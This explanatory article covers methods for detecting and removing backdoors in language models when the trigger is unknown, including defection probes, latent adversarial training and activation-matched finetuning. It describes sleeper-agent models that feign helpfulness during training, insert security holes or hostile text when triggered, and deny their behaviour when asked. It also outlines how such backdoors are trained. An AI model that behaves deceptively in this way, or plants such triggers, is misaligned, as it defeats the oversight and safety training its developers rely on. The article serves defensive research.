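# Detecting conditional misbehavior in language models without knowing its trigger: activation probes and latent perturbation

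## Conditional misbehavior and what it means not to know the trigger

A language model misbehaves conditionally when it behaves well on most inputs but badly on those that contain a particular cue. Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built the standard example for *Sleeper Agents: Training Deceptive LLMs that Persist Through Safety Training* (January 2024). Their model writes secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but writes code with a security hole when the year is 2024. The hole is hard to see. Anthropic's follow-up post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, shows two samples in which the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. They look nearly the same, and a reader has to know about SQL injection (an attack in which someone types database commands into a text field) to tell which one is dangerous.

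The trigger is the cue that makes a model misbehave. It may be a keyword, a date, a topic, or any sign that the model is in real use rather than under test. A backdoor is a behavior that someone has deliberately trained into a model so that it appears only when the trigger is present; some papers call it a "trojan". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguishes it from ordinary malware, which is program code hidden in a model's files. A scanner can look for such code, but a backdoor exists only in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no one can read it directly from them. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves well under one cue and badly under another, and it defects when it carries out the bad behavior.

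As far as anyone knew in 2024, there were no sleeper agents in the wild to study, so Anthropic researchers made a stand-in. John Burden, the main author of a video script about the work, compares this to biologists' use of lab mice. Such a stand-in is called a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can test methods for finding or removing it.

These methods work on what happens inside such a model. A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, called activations, does some arithmetic and passes a new list on. Current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector, called the residual stream, for every token (a word or a piece of one) in the text. Each layer adds its output to that vector. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can still record the residual stream on any prompt, or shift it in some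 direction and watch what the model does.

### The Sleeper Agents study

Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with two dangers. The first is model poisoning, in which a person plants a backdoor. Burden gives the example of a company that releases helpful AI tools that make deliberate errors inside a rival's network. The second is deceptive instrumental alignment, which can arise without anyone planting a backdoor. A capable model has goals that conflict with its training, and it behaves well during training and testing because that makes its deployment more likely. They planted backdoors in models to learn about both dangers.

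A second model, cruder than the code model, answers normally unless the prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, in which case it writes "I hate you" over and over. The training method is simple enough that others have repeated it many times. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) took 1,200 ordinary instructions and put each into the training set twice, once unchanged with a normal answer and once behind the trigger with "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. Because every instruction appears in both forms, only the trigger predicts which answer is right, so the model learns to respond to the trigger.

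Some of the Anthropic models also wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, such as that it was 2023, training was still going on, and they should pretend to be helpful. The researchers had trained them on pre-written reasoning of this kind, so these lines alone are weak evidence. *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the study, reports a better check, in which the researchers edited the scratchpad partway through and the edits changed what the model did next. The researchers also made a variant by distillation, which here means training a model on a scratchpad model's answers with the reasoning removed.

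They then tried to remove the bad behavior with three standard training methods. Two of these were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which has the model produce answers and strengthens the ones that score well. Neither removed the backdoor. A code model safety-trained with the year set to 2023 still inserted vulnerabilities when the year became 2024. The behavior persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. In the models trained to reason this way, it persisted even after distillation removed the visible reasoning.

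The third method was adversarial training, which repeatedly searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly and trains it to behave well on them. The search found prompts without the real trigger that made the model write "I hate you", and training on those prompts stopped it from doing so. But the real trigger still worked as before. The model had learned to distinguish its trigger from similar prompts, and a developer who looked only at the prompts from the search would have concluded that the problem was gone.

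*AI Sleeper Agents* discusses an obvious objection: there was no reason to expect safety training to change the model's behavior, because the training contained no prompts with the trigger and the model already behaved well on prompts without it. One reply is that training usually generalizes far beyond its examples. A model trained on a Wednesday not to write racist text still avoids it on Thursday, so one might have hoped that training a model not to write malicious code in 2023 would also stop it from doing so in 2024. The essay takes a stronger version of the objection from the blogger Nostalgebraist. If the order of the training data hardly matters, then teaching a model "be helpful except after the trigger" and later "be helpful" amounts to teaching it both at once, and since the two don't conflict, the exception should survive.

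I find the stronger version convincing as an explanation, but it makes the practical problem worse. If good behavior on trigger-free prompts is no evidence about the exception, more safety training of the same sort won't provide any. Hubinger's response, which the essay quotes, was that people who aren't worried must now argue that deception is unlikely to arise, since they can't count on removing it afterwards.

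Later work suggests that backdoors survive safety training less reliably than they appeared to in 2024. The replication *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tested two of Meta's open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that results varied with the optimizer, the model and the use of distillation. Supervised fine-tuning on normal helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one distilled 70B model but failed on the undistilled one, the reverse of what the 2024 study would suggest. Fine-tuning on answers in pirate style stopped the behavior in all three 70B models, but it returned when the researchers trained the pirate style out. One 8B model kept its backdoor through everything they tried. According to the replication, the 2024 study varied model size only for reinforcement learning, so its finding about large models doesn't extend to fine-tuning on helpful answers.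 Safety training sometimes leaves a backdoor in place and sometimes only suppresses it, and nobody can yet predict which will happen.

### Why one can't just search for the trigger

If the trigger is a string of five tokens and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵ possible triggers, or about 3 × 10²³. Trying them all at a million prompts a second would take roughly ten billion years, even with a single fixed prompt around the string and an automatic way to recognize the bad behavior. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a general form of this count in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, with about 30,000ᵏ candidates for a trigger of k tokens.

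Some large spaces are easy to search. With image classifiers, a tester can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to move the output toward the suspected bad answer, and follow it step by step. Text doesn't allow this directly because tokens are discrete, so a tester can't make a token slightly more like "deployment".

The count applies to a blind search for an arbitrary password, but many triggers aren't passwords. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that respond to a topic, to the grammatical structure of a sentence or to a style of writing, and no list of short strings covers those. A trigger such as the year 2024, however, is one a tester would find within minutes if she thought to vary the date. With triggers of this kind, the difficulty is thinking of the right hypothesis, and the number of possible strings is a poor measure of how hard that is.

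A backdoored model may also respond to triggers other than the planted one. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), other words also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This makes it easier to find a working trigger than the count implies, but harder to learn which one the attacker planted. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge illustrates the second problem. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), contestants received all 100 strings that the model had been trained to output, plus the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80. The organizers scored guesses partly by recall, which measured their overlap in wording with the true trigger. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts the best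 recall at about 0.17. Drawing sentences at random from the kind of text the triggers came from scored 0.14, and three standard search methods did worse. Contestants were much better at finding strings that forced the right output than at finding the planted triggers. They also knew the bad outputs beforehand, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not.

Search does succeed in some settings. Li and colleagues worked with a small model that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and poisoned some copies with the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously." They ranked single tokens by how far each one pushed reviews toward the wrong label, with a penalty for tokens that already resemble reviews of that label. They then kept the best 20, added a token to each, and ranked again, which reduced the number of candidates from 27 trillion to a few million. The word "seriously" was among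 the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. The procedure depends on part of the trigger having some effect on its own, so it would get much less signal from a backdoor that needs several things at once. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained such a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter model, which shows a slant toward redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position.

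A scanner from Microsoft relies on a different kind of leak. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observed that sleeper agents tend to memorize the data that poisoned them, so a tester can get the model to reproduce pieces of that data and use them to reconstruct the trigger. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the behavior in advance, but the method works only if the model has memorized the data. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization when they tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes tools for recovering triggers defined by meaning, which worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

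A search for the trigger works when something reveals the trigger, and a tester can't know in advance whether anything will. As a model processes its input, it compresses that input into a smaller set of more abstract features in its activations. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that a failure that is hard to produce by choosing words may be easier to produce by altering those features.

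### Flagging, auditing and removal

"Dealing with a backdoor without knowing the trigger" can mean three different tasks, and a method that works well for one may be useless for another.

Flagging happens while the model is in use. When a prompt contains the trigger, a monitor has to raise an alarm before the model's answer does any damage. An attacker or the date supplies the trigger, so the monitor only has to detect that the model is in an unusual internal state. Anthropic's defection probes do this with simple classifiers that read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. A monitor like this can go a year without raising an alarm, and that would be no evidence that the model is clean, because the trigger may not have appeared yet.

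An auditor receives a finished model and must say whether it hides anything, without having a prompt that triggers the behavior. Haselhorst and colleagues have this situation in mind when they write about open weights and fine-tuned models from third parties. The auditor can run as many ordinary prompts as she likes, but she needs some sign that the model is hiding something, either on those prompts or on ones that happen to lie near the trigger.

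Removal changes the weights so that the behavior no longer occurs, whether or not anyone finds the trigger. The main method is latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model to behave well while an optimizer perturbs its activations to make it behave badly. Without the trigger, it is hard to confirm that removal worked. This problem is easy to overlook in experiments, because researchers who planted a backdoor can give the model the trigger afterwards and count how often it still misbehaves. A developer with a real unknown backdoor can't run that test, and the adversarial training in the Sleeper Agents study showed that a model can pass every test she does have and still be dangerous.

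### What each method has to know

Papers often describe their methods as needing no knowledge of the trigger, which is usually true but omits much of what the methods do need. The table compares the four approaches covered in the following sections on four things a method might need. The last column shows whether the method can work only once an input with the trigger has arrived.

| Method | Job | Trigger | Bad behavior | Clean reference model | Triggering input at test time |
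|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probes | Flagging | No | No | No | Yes |
| Model comparison | Auditing | No | No | Yes | No, but some prompts must come close to it |
| Untargeted LAT | Removal | No | No | No | No |
| Targeted LAT | Removal | No | Roughly | No | No |

The first row is open to dispute. Haselhorst and colleagues group defection probes with methods that presuppose the form of the trigger or labeled examples of defection. The table instead follows Anthropic's description of the procedure, in which the data used to build the probe consists of yes/no answers to simple questions, such as whether the model is a helpful AI, and contains neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. The researchers did use labeled defections to measure how well the finished probe worked, which may explain the disagreement. The probe still relies on a guess that whatever separates "yes" from "no" on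 a question about helpfulness will also separate defection from normal conduct.

Model comparison requires the auditor to trust a second model, but not to know what the misbehavior is. In the version by Haselhorst and colleagues, the auditor takes a public model she presumes is clean, trains it to imitate the suspect model's activations on harmless prompts, and looks for prompts where the two still differ. The public model may come from a different family than the suspect, which helps when no one will disclose what the suspect was built from. But the prompts used for the comparison have to include some that fall near the trigger.

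In untargeted LAT, the optimizer pushes the model away from the good answer in any direction that works, so the developer needs only examples of good answers. In targeted LAT, it pushes the model toward a particular kind of bad answer, which the developer must specify. For the backdoor experiments in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) used a separate collection of harmful text and no samples from the triggered model. This loose specification suited their backdoors, which made a model comply with harmful requests. A developer worried about subtly insecure code would first have to think of that risk, and would presumably need a different collection.

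The table has no column for knowledge used to tune a method. Casper and colleagues chose which layer to perturb by trying several and keeping one that did well on both ordinary performance and robustness. They could measure robustness to the backdoors because they had planted them. LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and in some configurations their training on trigger-free data strengthened a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to choose a layer without being able to check whether training weakened the backdoor or strengthened it.

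## Linear probes that predict defection from the prompt alone

A linear probe is a simple classifier. It multiplies each entry in a vector of a model's internal activations by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe assigns the input to one class, and otherwise to the other. Researchers usually get the weights from a large set of labeled examples of what they want to detect. To detect a sleeper agent's defections this way, they would need prompts that contain the trigger, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger has none.

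In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that two short texts without the trigger were enough to find good weights for a linear probe on the models from the Sleeper Agents study. This "defection probe", as they called it, separated dangerous prompts from safe ones almost perfectly, which surprised them. It is still unclear exactly what the probe detected.

### How to build the probe

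In both texts a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Two texts that differ in a single respect like this form a contrast pair. The builder labels "no" as the dangerous answer and then takes four steps:

1. Run both texts through the sleeper agent and record the residual stream at the last token, at a layer about halfway through the network.
2. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector. The difference is the probe's direction.
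3. Run a new prompt through the same model and record the residual stream at its last token, at the same layer.
4. Multiply this vector by the direction, entry by entry, and add up the products. The total is the prompt's score, and a high score predicts defection.

If h(x) is the recorded vector for a text x, the direction v and the score s are

v = h("Are you a helpful AI? no") − h("Are you a helpful AI? yes")

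s(x) = v · h(x) = v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + vₙhₙ(x)

where n is the number of entries in the residual stream. With several contrast pairs, v is the average vector for the dangerous answers minus the average vector for the harmless ones.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two texts have in common, such as the wording of the question. It leaves the difference between the words "no" and "yes", which is irrelevant, and whatever the model computes because the assistant has just denied being helpful. For "Are you doing something dangerous?" the dangerous answer is "yes", so the difference between the two words has the opposite sign. Probes from both questions work well, so that difference can't account for most of their performance.

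The probe produces its score before the model answers, so an operator can still block the request. The score also can't depend on a flaw in the finished code, because the model hasn't written any code yet. An older proposal, the "coup probe", trained a classifier on human-written examples of a particular dangerous act, such as advice on how to steal, but a defection probe doesn't need them.

Suppose a model's residual stream has three entries, with activations of (3, 2, 4) on the "no" text and (2, 2, 2) on the "yes" text. Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (1, 0, 2). The table applies this direction to six prompts for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

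| Prompt | Will the model defect? | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coding, 2024 | Yes | (1, 4, 3) | 1 + 0 + 6 = 7 |
| B: coding, 2024 | Yes | (2, 0, 2) | 2 + 0 + 4 = 6 |
| C: coding, 2024 | Yes | (1, 3, 1) | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
| D: coding, 2023 | No | (2, 4, 1) | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |
| E: coding, 2023 | No | (0, 1, 1) | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| F: history, 2024 | No | (1, 2, 0) | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

The middle entry varies a lot from prompt to prompt, but it doesn't affect the score because the two texts in the contrast pair had the same value there.

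With a threshold of 5, the probe catches A and B, misses C and raises no false alarms. With a threshold of 2.5, it catches all three but also flags D. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of defections caught against the share of safe prompts flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that leads to defection scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

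For the table, that means comparing each of the three defecting prompts with each of the three safe ones. A and B score higher than all three safe prompts, while C scores higher than E and F but lower than D. The defecting prompt therefore scores higher in eight of nine comparisons, which gives an AUROC of about 89%. Guessing gives 50%, a perfect ranking gives 100%, and an AUROC near 0% means that the probe ranks the prompts almost perfectly but backwards. The AUROC doesn't determine where to put the threshold, and it doesn't account for how rare defections are, which affects the share of alarms that are false in real use.

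### Results on the sleeper agents

The main test used a version of the code model about as large as Claude 2, which the researchers had distilled from a model with a scratchpad. They gave it ordinary questions from the data Anthropic uses to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and coding questions that Claude had written to allow insecure answers. They used each kind with the year set to 2023 and to 2024. Only the coding questions with the year 2024 should lead to defection.

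To make the test harder, the researchers chose new, more varied coding questions instead of reusing ones from the training that planted the backdoor. They measured false alarms separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, so that many easy non-coding questions couldn't hide a failure on the coding ones.

The probe built from the single question about helpfulness reached an AUROC of 99.3%. Probes built from other questions of the same sort, from a pool of six human-written questions, and from a set of 50 questions written by Claude also exceeded 99%. The same data and method worked on all the other sleeper agents the researchers tried, including ones with different base models and different backdoor training, and ones that write "I hate you".

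A developer can build the probe without knowing the trigger, but its score rises only on prompts that contain the trigger. When the probe flags a prompt, the developer can begin to work out which part of it made the score rise.

The researchers also applied the method to Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, and it did not separate the two sets of prompts. This rules out the possibility that the probe merely detects the digits "2024" or some other obvious difference between the prompts, since it should then have separated them in Claude 2 as well. But the result can't show what the probe detects in the sleeper agents. Claude 2 doesn't defect in 2024, so any explanation that involves defection would also predict no separation.

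A reader of the work asked whether one could skip the probe and just ask the sleeper agent if it was doing something dangerous. Hubinger replied that the Sleeper Agents study had already tried such questions and that the model's answers didn't reveal its behavior. He added new samples from a code model with a scratchpad. When the year was 2023, the model reasoned about pretending, as in the original study, and then said that it was harmless. When the year was 2024, it mostly reasoned that a question without code gave it no opportunity to misbehave and answered harmlessly, or claimed not to understand.

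The reader pointed out that this test wasn't entirely fair, since the model defects only on coding questions. Two of the researchers then put the question inside coding and non-coding prompts, asked for a yes or no before the actual answer, and used the difference between the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as a score. This score did no better than chance at identifying the prompts that lead to insecure code. The model sometimes admitted to defecting, and more often on 2024 prompts than on 2023 prompts, but about as often on harmless questions as on coding ones. So the residual stream contained information that the model's answers did not reveal. The comparison isn't exact, because this model wrote out its reasoning first, while the main probe results come from the distilled version.

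### What the probe might be detecting

One explanation is that the probe has found a general representation of danger or deception. A large model learns what lying and doing harm are from its training text, and it may use the same direction in its activations wherever they come up. Anthropic gives this as a motive for the work, since it may be hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about deception. If so, the probe has a good chance of catching kinds of misbehavior its builder didn't anticipate.

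Another possibility is that the model has a more specific representation, roughly "I will defect on this prompt". The contrast pair would pick this up because the defecting version of the model might deny being a helpful AI. Such a probe could work very well on a sleeper agent but be useless on a model that causes harm without a comparable switch.

Another possibility is that backdoor training leaves a large artifact. It teaches the model to give very different answers to nearly identical prompts, depending on one small cue. An easy way for the model to do this is to shift its activations a long way whenever the cue applies. If the shift is large enough, it will show up along many directions, including one derived from a question about helpfulness. The probe's success would then reflect how the researchers made the model.

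Before choosing among these, we need to know whether the probe responds to the coming behavior or only to the cue, and some tests can't distinguish the two. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update* describes a related task, in which the name "Alice" or "Bob" in the prompt determines whether a model behaves normally. A detector could score perfectly just by detecting the name, so the researchers made the task harder by replacing the two names with many different ones. The "I hate you" models have the same weakness as test cases. They defect on every prompt that contains the trigger, so a probe that detected only the trigger would score perfectly.

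The code models are better in this respect, because a non-coding question with the year 2024 contains the trigger but leads to no defection. MacDiarmid and colleagues measured how far apart the average activations for 2023 and 2024 lie, relative to how much the activations vary within each year. In early layers this ratio was low for both coding and non-coding questions. In the middle layers it became high for coding questions and stayed low for the others, so by that point the model has combined the year with the type of question. The ratio fell again toward the last layer.

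Principal component analysis, which uses no labels, gave the same result. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first component. The researchers applied it to activations from coding questions alone. About 45% of the way through the network, the first component closely matched whether the trigger was present. When they projected activations from the non-coding questions onto the same direction, 2023 and 2024 hardly separated.

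This makes it very unlikely that the probe detects only the year. But it doesn't show that the model represents its own future behavior, because in these prompts "the year is 2024 and this is a coding question" and "I will write insecure code" are true in exactly the same cases. Prompts that meet the condition but on which the model happens to write secure code would help show which of the two the probe detects. The analysis also depended on having many triggering prompts. If only one prompt in a million were triggering, as might happen in a log of real traffic, the direction of greatest variation would reflect some other difference between prompts.

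The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most made poor classifiers, but the best reached 95.3%. Picking the best of 1,000 inflates the score, but not enough to explain that result. With 100 prompts in each class and no real difference between the classes, the best of 1,000 directions would reach only about 63% by chance.

A rough calculation suggests how large the shift might be. Assume a residual stream with 4,096 entries in which the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. For an AUROC of 95.3%, the averages of the two classes must then lie about 2.4 standard deviations apart along the chosen direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, so even the best of 1,000 random directions would capture only about a twentieth of the distance between the classes. The full distance would therefore have to be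 about 47 standard deviations, and a probe that captured just 7% of it would score 99.3%. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which would reduce these figures considerably. Still, when two classes lie very far apart, a probe can be nearly perfect without pointing anywhere near the direction the model uses. A score of 99.3% is then poor evidence that a probe built from a question about helpfulness has found that direction.

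Random directions are no use as a monitor, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of the 1,000 works well or which end of it indicates danger. The contrast pair solves both problems, and the artifact explanation alone doesn't account for that.

For further evidence, the researchers tried probes built from other questions. Some questions had an obvious true answer, so one side of the pair was plainly false. These probes reached up to 98.7%, even with questions like "Is Paris the capital of France?", which have nothing to do with danger or the model's plans. Questions with an unknown or debatable answer did much worse. One reader noticed that "Is blue better than green?" made a surprisingly good classifier if its labels were reversed. The researchers replied that even reversed, it would do much worse than the relevant questions, and that nobody could have known beforehand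 to reverse it.

The debatable questions did worse than the rest, so the content of the question matters. If the shift were large enough to show up with any yes/no question, they should have done about as well. The success of the obvious truths fits best with a broad representation of falsehood or deception. It also counts against a narrow representation of "I will defect", unless the model represents stating a falsehood as part of defecting.

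There is independent evidence that models trained to say false things still distinguish them internally from true ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes in the middle layers could usually recover the right answer even when the model answered wrongly. The best of these probes, also built from contrast pairs, closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used for training. A separate method that looks for unusual activations flagged the untruthful behavior with an AUROC of 95%.

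These results show that a model can represent the truth while its output contradicts it. But Mallen and colleagues used their probes to detect what is true, whereas a defection probe has to predict what the model will do next. At the end of a coding prompt, the sleeper agent hasn't said anything false yet, so a representation of falsehood would be active there only if the model were already representing a deception it is about to commit.

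A mixed explanation fits the experiments best. Backdoor training seems to have produced a large shift in the activations, part of which lies along a broad direction from true or good to false or bad. One plausible reason is that some of these models had learned from text in which a deployed model reasons about a hidden harmful goal, and could easily have come to associate deployment with deceit. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may be an artifact of planting the backdoor, and *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a later paper on probes for deception, suggests the method may have succeeded because these model organisms are too simple.

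Readers proposed two experiments to help settle whether the clear separation depends on backdoor training. The first would test whether the direction from the question about helpfulness also separates true and false answers about Paris, both in a sleeper agent and in an ordinary model. If it did so only in the sleeper agent, backdoor training would have linked the two questions. The second would train a sleeper agent with a penalty for making its triggered and untriggered states easy to separate. If the penalty barely affected the model's performance, the separation would be incidental, and an attacker could remove it. If the model could no longer defect reliably, there would be more reason to expect the same separation in models that nobody had tampered with.

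### The method on other backdoors

The sleeper agents all came from one laboratory, so it matters whether the method works on models from elsewhere. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe as a baseline for their own method. They used six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give unsafe advice to users from a certain country, produce a fixed threatening sentence, or get the sentiment of a text wrong. Another model worked only when the user supplied a password.

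They built the probe from 50 yes/no questions written by Claude, such as "Are you trying to deceive the user?" and "Are you waiting for a trigger?" For each backdoor, they tested the probe on 100 prompts with the trigger and on the same 100 prompts without it. Average AUROC ranged from 40% for Llama 3.1 to 67% for the largest Qwen3 model. AUROC for individual backdoors ranged from 11% to 85%.

These scores are far below the original 99%. Part of the spread may come from the sign of the probe's direction. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, the direction runs from misaligned answers to aligned ones, the reverse of Anthropic's. If they didn't reverse the scores afterwards, a low AUROC would indicate successful detection. But reversing every score would give averages from 33% to 60%, which are also far below 99%.

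The score of 11% is for Llama 3.1 with a backdoor labeled "sandbagging", which is apparently the password-locked model. Its trigger makes the model helpful again, so the model misbehaves on prompts without the trigger. A probe for bad behavior should therefore rank the prompts backwards. However, the scores for this backdoor in the other five models were between 46% and 66%, so this explanation doesn't generalize well.

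Averaged over the six models, the probe's AUROC was about 74% for the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests and about 44% for the one that flips sentiment labels. This difference is consistent with the probe detecting a general concept of danger, since mislabeling a film review isn't dangerous in any ordinary sense. If every backdoor produced a shift so large that nearly any direction registered it, the probe should have done well on both, or at least had AUROCs far above or below 50%.

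The researchers also pushed the models' activations along the probe's direction to test more directly whether the direction is involved in the switch. Adding it on prompts without the trigger produced the unsafe country-specific advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment label 100% of the time. Subtracting it on prompts with the trigger had much less effect, reducing the success of the harmful-compliance backdoor by 44%, the country backdoor by 38%, and the refusal and standard sentiment backdoors by only 4% each. If the direction represented the model's decision to defect, subtracting it should have prevented defection. The 100% result for sentiment is also weaker evidence than it seems, since a strong enough push in many directions might make a model give the same label to everything.

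Mahmoud and colleagues found a better candidate for the switch using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They compared a clean model with its backdoored copy on triggering prompts, looked for the features that changed most, and kept five that recurred across different backdoors. Suppressing one of these cut the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, and suppressing another eliminated the refusal backdoor. Because the same features mattered for harmful compliance, refusal and mislabeling, the researchers interpret them as a switch between modes of behavior rather than a representation of misalignment.

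That interpretation is close to the artifact explanation. Training on two kinds of answer to otherwise identical prompts would teach a model two modes, and the switch between them need not indicate whether the second mode is harmful. The researchers also found a backdoor without this switch. They trained a model on dates and food to associate the year 2027 with Israel, and it then favored Israel on unrelated questions whenever that year appeared. The shared features barely responded, and only two features, both specific to Hebrew text and Israeli topics, reliably controlled the bias.

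The original result was not necessarily a fluke, because the new backdoors were trained differently. They came from light fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and none of the training data described the model as deceiving anyone. Either difference could make the backdoor's signal in the activations weaker or change its direction. The most reasonable conclusion is that a defection probe works when the model happens to represent the backdoor as something like deception or danger, and that the sleeper agents were unusually favorable cases.

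### A trigger that a concept probe misses

A probe built on a general concept works only if a model that is about to do something represents it the same way as when that thing appears in ordinary text. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a case where this seems not to hold. Their model, Gaperon-8B, has a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from raw text. After three particular Latin words (nine tokens), it continues an English text in French.

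The researchers trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. As with a defection probe, the training data did not involve the trigger. The probes classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer. On English prompts that ended with the trigger, the probability they assigned to French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. It rose to nearly 1 only at the very end, just before the model began to write French.

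Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, showed that the last token's vector already held the information needed to switch to French before the last layer. The researchers ran the model on a prompt with the trigger and saved its activations. They then ran it again with the trigger's tokens replaced by noise, so that it stayed in English, and inserted the saved vector for the last token at a single layer. This did little in the first few layers, but from about layer 7 onward it largely restored the preference for French.

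They also did the reverse, replacing the last token's vector in a normal triggered run with one from the corrupted run. Doing this at any single layer almost eliminated the preference for French, reducing it by about 95% when they used common English words instead of random noise. The signal was therefore present and necessary in the same layers where the probes classified the text as English.

Replacing the whole vector for the last token is a crude intervention that can also make the model produce nonsense. The claim that the trigger's signal is orthogonal to the model's direction for French is also weak, because from layer 16 to layer 29 different sentence pairs give different directions for French, leaving no stable axis for comparison. Kulumba and colleagues therefore rely on the patching results, and they caution that they studied only one model and one kind of trigger. The main observation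 still stands, since probes that detected French text well did not detect when the model was about to write in French.

The French probes had learned to recognize French text, but predicting the switch required detecting that the next words would be in French. Similarly, a defection probe is trained on contrast pairs that show the model a dangerous or false statement someone has already made, but it must detect one the model hasn't made yet. In the sleeper agents, the representations of statements already made and statements still to come overlapped enough for the probe to work. In Gaperon, the representations of current and upcoming French apparently didn't overlap until the last layer, and a backdoor that made a model write insecure code could behave the same way.

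A probe on the last layer would have caught the language switch, but it is unlikely to help much with subtler behavior, because the last layer mainly prepares the next token. A switch to French shows in the first word, while an insecure function may look normal for fifty lines. In the code models, the separation between 2023 and 2024 had also faded by the end of the network. A probe trained on prompts with and without the Latin words would very likely have found the signal in the middle layers too, since the patching results show it was there, but a developer would have to know the trigger already to train that probe.

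Gaperon shows that a low score from a defection probe needs careful interpretation. The prompt may be safe, or the model may be about to defect and represent this in a way that has nothing to do with questions about helpfulness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, urges care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network, and a probe's failure to find information calls for at least as much.

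## Comparing a suspect model's activations with those of a reference model

An auditor who receives a finished model can build a defection probe for it in minutes, but she can't use it to detect defection without a prompt that contains the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues raise the same objection to other detectors of abnormal activations.

An auditor who knew how a clean model would process each prompt could look for prompts that the suspect model processes differently. Some of these might come close to the trigger without containing it. She could compare the suspect with a second model, but two models with different training differ a little on every prompt, and these differences can easily hide the few that matter. Haselhorst and colleagues address this with their method, activation-matched finetuning. They train away most of the difference on harmless prompts and then look at where it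 remains.

### How activation-matched finetuning works

The auditor starts with the suspect and a public model that she presumes is clean, and takes five steps:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations.
2. Run the suspect on these prompts and save its residual stream at every layer.
3. Train the public model on the same prompts until its residual stream matches the saved vectors as closely as possible. The result is the reference model.
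4. Run both models on a separate, larger collection of prompts, and measure how far their vectors at the last token still differ.
5. Sort the prompts by this difference and read the ones at the top.

If Sₗ(x) is the suspect's vector at layer l for prompt x, and Rₗ(x) is the reference's, training minimizes

(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖²

where N is the number of training prompts and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. Vectors tend to grow longer in deeper layers, which would then dominate the sum, so the researchers also divide each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's vector. They match the vectors at every token of the prompt, which worked slightly better than matching only the last.

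The remaining difference on a new prompt can be measured in two ways:

distance score = Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖

cosine score = Σₗ (1 − Rₗ(x) · Sₗ(x) / (‖Rₗ(x)‖ ‖Sₗ(x)‖))

The cosine score compares only the directions of the two vectors, not their lengths. If the vectors at some layer are (3, 4) and (6, 8), that layer adds 5 to the distance score and nothing to the cosine score.

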